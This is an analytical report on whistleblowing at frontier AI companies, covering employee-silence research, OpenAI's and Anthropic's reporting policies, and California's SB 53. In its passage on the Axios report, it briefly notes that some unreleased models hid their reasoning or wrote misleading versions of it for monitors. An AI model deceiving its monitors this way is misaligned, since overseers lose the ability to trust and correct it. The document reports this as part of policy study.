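The larger problem is that AIWI worked from public sources. It asked the whistleblowers to review their case studies but did not contact the companies. Its database would therefore omit concerns that managers resolved quickly, as well as those that employees dropped after managers ignored them. Suppose that staff at each of two companies raise 100 concerns in a year. Managers resolve 90 at the first company and ten at the second, and at each company five of the ignored concerns reach a journalist. The database would then show five failures of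 internal channels at each company, even though the first company resolved nine times as many concerns.

For the same reason, little can be concluded from AIWI's statement that internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in the anonymous cases it highlights. The statement may be true, but AIWI's summaries seldom mention what the sources had tried before they spoke to a reporter. The xAI safety staff case is an exception, because former employees described repeatedly warning management.

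The six named cases have similar limits. AIWI finds that all of them had some effect on the company, but this is to be expected of cases that are well known enough to find. They are more useful for showing how much outcomes vary for the people who raise concerns. Three of the six people founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and Jones is still at Microsoft. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remained unemployed.

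Even anonymous sources sometimes risked being identified. According to one of the sixteen accounts, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles based on leaks, and it helped work out which employees had had access to the leaked information.

### Open letters and the press in 2026

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies also published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The right-to-warn letter had only 13 signatories.

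Far more people signed the 2026 letter than the 2024 letter, but the two asked for different things. The 2024 signatories wanted new reporting channels because they did not trust the existing ones, so their letter is direct evidence of a problem with those channels. The 2026 signatories wanted a government to act. No company's internal channel could have arranged an international agreement, so an employee could have full confidence in those channels and still sign. Joining 1,100 colleagues in a request to the government is also safer than accusing one's own employer of something specific.

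Four months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some of those models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

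OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that there is a serious risk. Because the sources were anonymous and included people outside the companies, the article cannot show how widespread the fears are among staff.

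Mills describes employees arguing openly inside the companies about whether to release or even train new models, so the Axios report does not prove that staff had nowhere to raise concerns internally. Their leaders knew of the danger and had talked about it in public, but the worried employees had no way to change the decision. A hotline that informs executives does not help when they already have the information and disagree. Talking to a journalist puts outside pressure on them.

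Evidence against an internal channel is stronger when someone has tried it and can show what happened. Jones could produce the message showing that his report was closed the day he made it. The anonymous sources at Anthropic and OpenAI may have had similar experiences, but newspaper readers cannot tell whether they did or whether they received a full hearing and lost the argument.

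## Why do people who see a problem stay silent?

Everyone in these disputes eventually told somebody. Colleagues who saw the same problems and said nothing left no record, so the best evidence about people who stay silent comes from research in hospitals, factories and offices.

### Better hospital teams, more reported errors

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a group of Harvard researchers who were counting drug errors in hospitals. Across eight nursing units, she found higher detected error rates where staff gave their nurse manager and unit better ratings, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, an online summary of her 1996 paper. She had expected well-led units to make fewer errors.

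Her explanation was that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Differences in the severity of patients' illnesses did not account for the pattern. A second researcher, who had seen neither the ratings nor the error counts, spent a couple of days in each unit and found that some were far more open about mistakes than others. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse from a punitive unit recalls being made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the more open units, managers often discussed their own mistakes with staff.

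Edmondson studied only eight units and could not show that the open ones made fewer errors. But her result still casts doubt on judging a reporting channel by how many reports come in. An AI company that receives no reports of near-misses may have had none, or its staff may be afraid to mention them.

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, called what the open units had "psychological safety", which is team members' shared belief that the team will not "embarrass, reject, or punish someone for speaking up". She wanted to know which teams did the things that help a team learn, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. She surveyed 427 people in 51 teams at one manufacturing company and asked outsiders who knew each team's work to rate it.

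Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the differences between teams in this behaviour when team members described it themselves, and 35% when the outsiders rated it. The lower figure is safer to rely on, because people who like their team may give it high marks on every question. The outsiders also gave better performance ratings to teams that showed more of this behaviour.

Members of the same team tended to agree about how safe it was to speak up, but teams within the company differed a good deal. A company-wide average could therefore look healthy even if one team, perhaps the one testing the most dangerous model, had learned to keep quiet.

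### The reasons people give

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees, recruited from part-time MBA classes, for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 34 (85%) remembered at least one important issue that they had felt unable to raise with a boss. The most common was the poor performance of a colleague or superior, which 37.5% mentioned, while 35% had kept quiet about problems with how the organisation worked and 20% about ethics or fairness.

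The interviewees most often feared getting a bad name (30%) or damaging a relationship (27.5%). A quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference, 22.5% feared punishment such as losing a job or promotion, and 20% did not want to hurt someone else.

Interviewees described how getting a bad name at work can lead to losing a job. Once colleagues think of someone as a troublemaker, they hear her questions as complaints and stop including her in discussions. She then finds it harder to get help with her work, and her performance suffers. This can happen without anyone deciding to punish her, and she would have trouble proving retaliation.

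Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. A problem can be common knowledge among staff and still not reach senior managers. The sample was small and drawn largely from fields such as finance and consulting, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but discomfort about speaking up seems common. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

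### Unspoken rules

Some people stay silent without feeling threatened. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) report four studies of the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In the first, they interviewed people at a large corporation and found that such beliefs held them back even from making suggestions meant to help the company. Detert and Edmondson write that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than as sharp fear (quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*).

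The blog post From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists the five beliefs they identified. Put as rules, they are roughly these:

- Do not criticise something the boss may have created or feel attached to.
- Do not speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Do not go over the boss's head.
- Do not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to harm your career.

An anonymous hotline helps with the last rule, but using one usually means breaking the third, and often the second. An engineer who thinks it is improper to go around her manager with a half-formed worry will not call the hotline, however well it protects her name. To reach her, the company would have to tell staff plainly that it wants to hear incomplete concerns and that going around a manager is acceptable.

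### Fear and futility

People who see a problem may stay silent because they fear punishment or because they think reporting it would change nothing. Fear and futility call for different remedies, so it matters which is stronger.

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found that explaining why people stay silent is different from explaining why they speak up. It combined the results of earlier studies and found only a weak negative correlation (−0.15) between how much people speak up and how much they hold back. An engineer can't both raise and withhold the same concern, but over a year she might report ten software faults and never mention her doubts about her director's judgement.

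They then compared how well two beliefs predicted each behaviour. One was psychological safety, and the other was perceived impact, which is the belief that speaking up is likely to change something. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* gives the figures, which come from 162 papers:

| Behaviour | Share of explained variation due to psychological safety | Share due to perceived impact |
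|---|---|---|
| Staying silent | 85% | 11% |
| Speaking up | 28% | 67% |

These are shares of the variation that the researchers' model could explain, not of all the differences between people. Even so, fear better explains why people hold things back, while futility better explains why they do not speak up more. Sherf and colleagues found the same pattern when they followed a group of employees for six months. The two beliefs predicted later behaviour, but behaviour did not predict later beliefs, which makes it less likely that people were adjusting their beliefs to justify their past behaviour.

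Simple counts of people's reasons for staying silent show little difference between futility and fear of punishment. Among Milliken and colleagues' 40 interviewees, the numbers citing each reason differed by only one. In 30 cases of well-known whistleblowers, Beri and Baker found clear signs of social pressure in 14, fear of retaliation in 13 and doubt that anyone would act in 12. They could not tell in many other cases, and all 30 people reported despite any such worries.

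For an AI developer, the finding suggests that confidentiality and protection from retaliation matter most when someone is deliberately withholding a concern. They probably matter less for near-misses. Reporting a software fault that embarrasses nobody carries little risk, but it takes time, and a technician who has never seen a report lead to a repair may not bother.

### What might change people's minds

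There is plenty of evidence that people speak up more when managers ask for dissent, respond well to it, and show staff what happened as a result. SIOP, a professional society for organisational psychologists, describes leadership as perhaps one of the best-supported influences on speaking up, and notes that hostile supervisors are associated with less of it. Sherf and colleagues' results suggest combining visible follow-up on suggestions, to make speaking up feel worthwhile, with anonymous channels or protection from punishment, to make people less afraid.

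Most of this evidence comes from comparing workplaces rather than changing them. Approachable managers may make teams more outspoken, but confident staff may also make managers more approachable. A review by CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, found 350 potentially relevant studies on psychological safety, but it was searching for factors that predict it. A stronger test would train randomly chosen managers to invite dissent, then compare the concerns raised in their teams with those raised elsewhere. Sherf and colleagues' six-month study provides better evidence of cause and effect than a single survey, but it measured beliefs without trying to change them.

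Edmondson's results also give some reason to doubt that training managers would achieve much by itself. When she compared teams, the resources, information and rewards they received from the company strongly predicted their psychological safety. Coaching by the team leader was a weaker predictor and narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant when she analysed individual answers. One help-desk team remained in conflict despite its leader's reported efforts to coach it. If an AI company promotes only people who launch products on time, staff will notice, even if their manager invites objections in every meeting.

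Researchers also do not always measure the same thing. Edmondson measured the belief that speaking up is safe separately from the behaviour it was supposed to encourage, and she checked that her survey questions about the two formed separate groups. *Safety First* (2026), a study that asked employees whether they used AI tools at work, instead averages 11 questions into one psychological safety score, including one on whether team members raise concerns about plans or decisions. A team therefore scores as safer partly because its members speak up, so the score can't explain why they do.

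### Pressures on AI staff

Money discourages employees at AI companies from speaking up. OpenAI's old exit agreements threatened equity that people had already earned. Employees normally lose unvested equity when they leave, so a company doesn't need to threaten it. The sums can be enormous. Beri and Baker cite Altman's statement that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Colleagues also share in the company's success, so a report that delays a launch may cost the whole team money. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to act dishonestly as a group when they share the rewards, and suggests that a launch or a rise in a company's market value could have this effect.

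Staff from abroad may have more to lose by speaking up. An employee whose right to live in a country depends on her employer's sponsorship could lose her home there as well as her job if she is dismissed. There seem to be no figures on how often this keeps AI staff quiet. Beri and Baker propose special US visas for international whistleblowers, mainly to encourage reports of violations outside the United States.

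The job market for AI researchers is small and lucrative. Beri and Baker describe the industry as relatively tight-knit, which makes a reputation for disloyalty harder to escape. The same people meet at conferences and parties, so a researcher's next employer may well know her last manager. But companies that compete hard for researchers may overlook a dispute with a rival. A well-known scientist can probably count on this more than a junior engineer or a contractor.

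Loyalty to the mission could also keep people quiet. Many AI staff believe that someone will build very powerful systems and that their own employer is more careful than its competitors. To them, a report that slows the company down might seem to help a less careful competitor take the lead. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it from other industries. Beri and Baker studied 30 famous whistleblowers and found clear signs in only two cases that worry about harming the organisation had deterred them. However, none of the 30 worked in AI, and people who put the organisation first would be less likely to become famous whistleblowers.

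The effect of competitive pressure is better documented. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on interviews with people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Promotions depended on meeting launch deadlines and improving metrics, so colleagues had little reason to stop for an ethical concern that might stall a product. One interviewee said that being loud about "putting more brakes on it was a risky thing to do". Some interviewees were nervous about being recorded or quoted, even in academic research. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes a co-author of a report commissioned by the US government, who said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate".

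Many AI risks are also matters of judgement, so people who worry about them may find the rule about solid data hard to satisfy. An accountant who finds a forged invoice can point to it, but a researcher who thinks a model behaved too well during testing may have only a few odd transcripts and a theory. She can't always appeal to the law either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a clearly risky release may still be legal. Beri and Baker recommend that a whistleblower office include advisers who can help people decide whether they have reasonable cause for concern. Such advice would be useful before a formal report, when an employee most needs to know whether her worry makes sense to anyone else.

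### What insiders have told AIWI

In 2025, while campaigning for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, AIWI released remarks from its interviews with current and former staff. One insider expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Milliken and colleagues heard much the same from people in finance and consulting. A ban on dismissing whistleblowers would do little to reassure this person, because it would not stop an employer from retaliating in smaller ways, such as leaving her out of meetings.

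Another knew little about the company's whistleblowing procedures and added that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". This is understandable, because asking how to report something suggests that you have something to report. A company can avoid the problem by putting its procedures where staff can read them without asking.

AIWI also reports fear among the AI employees it interviewed, and says that some suspect a report would achieve nothing. The published remarks help explain why an insider might stay silent, but AIWI was arguing for change and chose which ones to publish, so they can't show how many insiders do.

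AI staff do speak up about some issues. More than 1,300 lab employees, including senior researchers, signed the July letter on pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). Signing broke few of the unspoken rules, because the letter did not accuse anyone's manager of a mistake. An employee could sign it comfortably and still say nothing about a rushed test on her own team.

### Surveys of AI staff

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of psychological safety in the research teams of frontier developers. The closest surveys cover a wider group or measure something else.

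*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,260 people who work in AI and machine learning, 796 of whom completed the questionnaire. The questions covered whether people felt their perspective was valued when it differed from others', and how their employer handled misconduct. The paper concluded that reporting and handling misconduct remained a problem. But more than half of those who finished were in universities, many joined the survey through groups for under-represented minorities, and all answered between November 2023 and March 2024, before the right-to-warn letter.

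*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) is a survey of software practitioners in general. Among the 123 respondents who said their software had ethical issues, 61% felt that their opinions on those issues were valued. About 25% said they could rarely or never intervene, and 19% rarely or never shared their views with more senior colleagues. More respondents felt that their opinions weren't valued than withheld them from senior colleagues, which suggests that many had spoken up without feeling heard.

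Some ratings of "speak-up culture" at AI companies are based on published policies and reflect little of what staff experience. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI 75% because its framework promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Devin Kim says xAI dismissed him after he pressed for safeguards. His claim is unproven, but a rating based only on the framework could not take it into account even if it were proven.

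AIWI and Coventry University are running a more direct survey, asking staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta which concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to be public yet. AIWI says it does not intend to compare companies, and doing so may be hard because all the questions are optional, including the one about where a person works.

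The reluctance to speak up that the survey studies may also keep people from answering it. AIWI promises complete anonymity, with "no metadata collection", but it also needs to screen out people who only pretend to work at an AI company. It therefore includes trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". That phrase may refer to something harmless, such as how long each person takes. But a nervous employee who reads both statements could reasonably decide not to take the survey, and her answers would be among the most useful.

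## How do the internal channels at AI companies work?

An employee deciding whether to report a problem will want to know who will read the report and what they will do about it, but few AI developers publish this information. OpenAI has published a policy covering every kind of concern, and Anthropic has published one for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

Suppose an engineer discovers that her company launched a model without running a test that its safety framework requires. The test would have measured how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon. When she asked her manager about it, he said the launch date could not move. She doesn't know who decided to launch the model or whether that person knew the test had been skipped.

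### The missing test at OpenAI

OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in the normal course of their work, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context. Staff who have tried that without success can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that Compliance manages. The line is open around the clock and accepts spoken and written reports. Compliance can send questions through the line to people who report anonymously, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify them.

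Compliance would treat the missing test as misconduct if someone had broken a law or deliberately violated OpenAI's AI safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. Staff check for conflicts of interest and pass the case to an investigation team, which gathers documents and interviews people. The investigator determines whether anyone broke a law or policy, discusses the findings with departments such as HR, and settles the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The reporter receives an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. After some cases, including those involving retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may contact her again 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has punished her for reporting.

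If Compliance treats the report as a safety concern, it works with subject experts to review whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. It can conclude that they did, or pass the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee.

The review would work well if the executive who approved the launch had assumed that the test was complete. Compliance would tell him that it wasn't, and he could suspend the model. But if he had known the test was missing, listened to the safety staff and launched anyway, compliance could find that the right person had made an informed decision and close the review. Nobody would have to decide whether he was wrong, or whether the Preparedness Framework allowed him to skip the test.

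That is defensible when staff merely disagree about a risk, because compliance officers are not biologists and would probably make worse technical decisions than the people they overruled. It is harder to defend when the framework required the test, because a safety framework is supposed to limit what executives can decide under pressure. OpenAI nevertheless lists failure to comply with the framework as a safety concern.

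OpenAI sets deadlines only in its procedure for misconduct. For a safety concern, it promises to tell the person who raised it when the review has ended, but sets no deadline for any response. A delay in handling a safety concern could do more damage than a delay in handling expenses fraud, because the public is already using the model.

OpenAI forbids retaliation against people who raise either kind of concern in good faith. Its definition of retaliation includes a pattern of isolating someone, the sort of subtle penalty that one insider told AIWI to expect. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Managers need to be able to criticise the work of someone who has made a report, but a manager who wanted to punish that person would probably also describe the punishment as performance management.

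OpenAI makes firmer confidentiality promises to people who report concerns in the European Union than to those elsewhere. In the EU, it promises not to disclose the person's identity, or details that could reveal it, to anyone beyond authorised staff without the person's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. Elsewhere, it promises to share names only with a limited number of people who need to know them, and OpenAI decides who those people are.

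### The missing test at Anthropic

Anthropic gave staff the current version of its reporting policy in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. The revision lets staff ask informally about a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) without the conversation counting as a report. An engineer who notices a missing test, for example, could describe it to someone and ask whether it matters. This should suit people who think they need solid data before speaking up. But if the engineer later reports the problem anonymously, the person she talked to will probably recognise her report.

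An Anthropic employee can make a formal report by email or through a hotline run by an outside company. Only the hotline is designed for anonymous reports. When Anthropic first published its whistleblowing policy, the hotline was run by NAVEX, a compliance software firm, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of putting the RSP into practice, investigates by default. At the end of 2025, this was the co-founder Jared Kaplan. He would understand the rule the engineer thinks the company has broken, and could find out about the test quickly. But he may have been involved in the launch, and any breach of the RSP reflects on his own work, so the engineer can report to certain other leaders instead. This option is less useful to her because she doesn't know who was responsible.

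Anthropic asks reporters to leave out sensitive technical details. In this case, leaving them out does little to weaken the engineer's report. She can name the model, the test and the launch date without repeating the test's questions, some of which might help someone who wanted to make a weapon, and an investigator inside the company can look up the questions. The request would be harder to follow if she were arguing that the questions were too easy to reveal a dangerous model, because she could hardly make that argument without discussing them.

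Her report also has to concern the RSP. Anthropic offers staff two other channels, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it describes only the RSP channel as anonymous. The RSP's thresholds cover biological weapons, so a report about a missing biological test plausibly qualifies. They don't cover cyber-attacks, which Anthropic addresses in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document published in December 2025 to meet the requirements of SB 53 and other regulations.

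So if the missing test had measured the model's skill at cyber-attacks, the engineer might have been reporting a breach of the Frontier Compliance Framework rather than the RSP. That would arguably be more serious, since Anthropic uses the framework to comply with the law and calls the RSP voluntary. But the procedure Anthropic has published is for the RSP. When AIWI examined the policy in December 2025, Anthropic was handling other kinds of violation under policies it had not made public.

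### What SB 53 requires of a channel

California does not leave the design of these channels entirely to the companies. SB 53 applies some of its rules to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or has begun to. It reserves the duty to run an internal channel for large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, sets four conditions:

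- The company must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously.
- Each month, it must tell the reporter how its investigation is going and what it has done in response.
- At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
- If a reporter has alleged wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share does not apply to that person.

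The last condition frees the company from having to show the report to the accused executive, but doesn't expressly forbid the company to do so. It also depends on what the reporter wrote. If the engineer doesn't know who approved the launch and so reports only that a test is missing, the executive who gave the approval could receive her report in the next quarterly batch.

The quarterly rule still makes it harder for a compliance team to bury a report, since the directors should see both the complaint and the company's answer to it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, describes this as a way for the board to oversee the channel itself.

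LawAI also criticises the word "reasonable", which SB 53 does not define. A company could put the channel under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive whom staff might want to report. The law also does not explicitly stop a company from trying to work out who sent an anonymous report.

### How the two policies compare with the law

OpenAI's policy meets the first condition and leaves the others unclear. Its two procedures compare with the law as follows:

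| SB 53's condition | OpenAI's procedure for misconduct | OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous process | Integrity Line | Integrity Line |
| Monthly updates to the reporter | An update within 30 days, then word of the outcome | Word when the review has ended |
| Quarterly sharing with officers and directors | May notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are | May pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee |
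| Exception for an accused officer or director | A check for conflicts of interest before the case goes to a team | None stated |

These gaps do not prove that OpenAI is breaking the law. SB 53 requires a company to send monthly updates, but not to promise them in a particular document, and OpenAI may well send them. But the engineer can't tell from the policy what she is entitled to, so if two months pass without an update, she may think that is normal.

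The law also presupposes an investigation for the company to report on, while OpenAI insists that its safety review is not a formal investigation. A court might accept the review as an investigation in the ordinary sense of the word, but there seems to be no ruling on this yet.

The engineer may be able to avoid the problem by mentioning SB 53 in her report. The law requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own published framework on catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If the Preparedness Framework is the one OpenAI publishes for this purpose, even unintentionally skipping a test it requires could break state law. OpenAI treats any violation of law as misconduct, so mentioning SB 53 could get her a proper investigation, with deadlines.

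Anthropic's RSP policy doesn't show whether the company meets the four conditions, because it was not written for that purpose. It provides an anonymous hotline and a way to bypass the default investigator. But an employee could use the RSP channel without alleging any breach of SB 53, and a report that did allege one might fall under a different, unpublished policy. Outsiders would need to see that policy to check the company's monthly updates and quarterly reports.

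No later version of either reporting policy seems to be public. OpenAI was still displaying the January text in July 2026, and Anthropic's change log listed nothing newer when the company last updated it in May. However, the rules that Anthropic's channel is meant to enforce have changed. Anthropic wrote its reporting policy to match version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Most of the revisions up to May were small, but an employee should check that she is citing the current version.

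### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 guarantees the anonymous internal reporting process only to "covered employees", whose jobs include dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The definition excludes contractors, even those who work closely with the models.

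It is also hard to apply to employees. LawAI points out that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. An engineer who runs biological tests is almost certainly covered, but one who works on the billing system and happens to see a blank line in the launch checklist probably is not.

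Covered status may not matter much when an employee reports a missing test. Older California law protects any employee who reports to a government agency, or to someone in the company with power to correct the problem, what she reasonably believes is a violation of law. That now includes violations of SB 53, so the billing engineer could rely on this protection if skipping the test broke the company's published framework. Covered status becomes important when the company has followed all its rules and an employee still thinks the model is dangerous. SB 53 protects covered employees who report such a danger if it is "specific and substantial" and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of incident.

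According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the law passed, narrowed protection to staff in safety roles. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the reasons, and his office declined to name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies had worried about bad publicity and about exposing trade secrets if too many people qualified.

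The worry about revealing information to competitors makes some sense for reports to outsiders, but much less for an internal channel, since an employee who writes to her own company's compliance team reveals nothing to a competitor. A developer gains little by restricting the channel to covered employees, and it loses reports that others might have sent. OpenAI lets all its personnel use its Integrity Line.

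SB 53's retaliation clause protects a covered employee who warns of a catastrophic risk, which by definition has not happened yet. The Public Press therefore goes too far when its comparison with other industries' laws marks SB 53 as giving no protection to people who speak up before harm occurs. Most of the incidents in the law's definition do involve harm that has already happened, but that definition mainly determines which employees are covered and which incidents the company must report. The high threshold for a catastrophic risk is the more serious obstacle, because few people can estimate in advance whether a faulty model would kill 40 people or 60.

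### Good faith and reasonable cause

Even a covered employee can use the channel properly and still lack protection from retaliation. SB 53 lets her use the anonymous process if she believes "in good faith" that her information shows a danger or a violation, but it forbids retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause to believe" this. Good faith requires honesty, while reasonable cause also requires facts that would lead a sensible person to the same belief.

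Suppose the engineer saw an empty row in the launch spreadsheet and reported in good faith that nobody had run the test. The results were in another file, which a colleague could have shown her. If her manager works out who sent the report and takes her off the project, a court might decide that the empty row did not give her reasonable cause for her belief. LawAI says she would then have no claim under SB 53's ban on retaliation, even though she was entitled to use the channel.

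There is a case for two standards, one for internal reports and one for lawsuits. A company benefits from hearing sincere concerns even when they are mistaken, because the mistakes are easy to clear up, whereas a lawsuit is expensive and should require more than sincerity. But an engineer can't know beforehand whether a court would find her reasons good enough. People with early, incomplete worries are the most likely to be put off, and the company has the best chance of fixing a problem at that stage.

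OpenAI's own promise is more generous. It defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred", or that a safety concern needs more attention. The engineer with the empty row could probably meet that test, since she would only have to show that the matter was worth checking. It is less certain that she could enforce the promise. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that nothing in the policy makes the promise legally binding beyond existing legal protections, and that American technology companies' employment contracts usually let them dismiss staff at will.

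### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's policy

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's three-page policy from 2024 and sent the company 13 recommendations. It judged that the 13-page policy of January 2026 wholly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations.

The three critical improvements were giving Compliance the central role instead of the legal team, creating a separate category for safety concerns, and setting deadlines for replying to people who file reports. AIWI welcomed the deadlines but did not mention that they appear only in the misconduct procedure. Its count of eight also includes recommendations that OpenAI only partly met, which makes the score hard to interpret.

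AIWI found several gaps that would affect the engineer. She has no right to appeal if Compliance closes its review and she disagrees. OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is of the legal department or senior executives, and it publishes no measure of whether the system works. AIWI also listed four SB 53 requirements missing from the text, including monthly updates and quarterly reports to officers and directors. Its list also includes a separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders. That would be good practice, but the law does not require it and only excuses the company from sharing a report with anyone accused in it.

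AIWI calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published. This is fair, but the only other published policy was partial.

AIWI advises consulting an independent lawyer before making any serious report inside a company. It cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. On its own, this does not show that internal reporting is especially dangerous. About three-quarters of the programme's successful whistleblowers also started internally, so internal reporters would probably make up most of the retaliation cases even if everyone faced the same risk. But 95% is well above three-quarters, and the risk might be higher for internal reporters because an employer can punish only the people it knows about, and it often learns of them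 through an internal report.

### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI began a campaign called "Publish Your Policies" in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and legal scholars. The campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, ranks disclosure in three levels. At level 0, a company discloses little more than the existence of a policy and perhaps a contact address. At level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including who can use it, how investigations work and how long they take. At level 2, it publishes results, such as the number of reports, how satisfied the reporters were and how many of them later left the company.

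AIWI argues that publishing a whistleblowing policy does a company no harm, because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. Publication also lets employees read the rules in private. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when staff had taken training on internal whistleblowing, which would deter anyone with something to report. AIWI acknowledges that a published policy can still be bad, but outsiders can at least point out its faults.

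Only OpenAI had reached level 1 when the campaign started. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, that it planned to share more, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic published its RSP policy that December. AIWI described it as the first of these companies to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That description is generous because California had passed SB 53 three months earlier, though the law does not require companies to publish their reporting policies.

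No AI developer in AIWI's table had reached level 2, though doing so is fairly common elsewhere. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies that AIWI cites, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy and to have it reviewed internally and externally, but AIWI did not know what the company would measure or whether it would publish the results.

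### What other developers have disclosed

The Future of Life Institute gave nine companies grades for "governance and accountability" in its July 2026 ratings. Three of the four indicators behind each grade concern whistleblowing, namely how open the company is about its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth is the company's legal structure and mission. The table sets the grades from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) beside what the companies have made public:

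| Developer | Public information about its reporting policy | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy for RSP breaches | B |
| OpenAI | Policy for all concerns | C |
| Google DeepMind | No full policy as of January 2026 | C− |
| Meta | No full policy as of January 2026 | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | No published policy | D− |
| xAI | No full policy as of January 2026 | F |
| Z.ai | No published policy | F |
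| DeepSeek | No published policy | F |
| Mistral | No full policy as of December 2025 | F |

Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI, although OpenAI has published the fuller policy. The grades also reflect company structure and past conduct, and each of the seven reviewers could decide how much weight to give each indicator, so readers can't tell how much of the gap is due to reporting channels. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, so the grades don't reflect those dismissals.

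Meta's case shows why a whistleblowing policy should not be judged by its text alone. The institute considered Meta's policy reasonable but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Fortune (2025) reported that, at the end of 2025, Meta was the only one of five American companies that had not answered the institute's survey. Meta answered the 2026 survey, and its overall rank rose from sixth to fourth.

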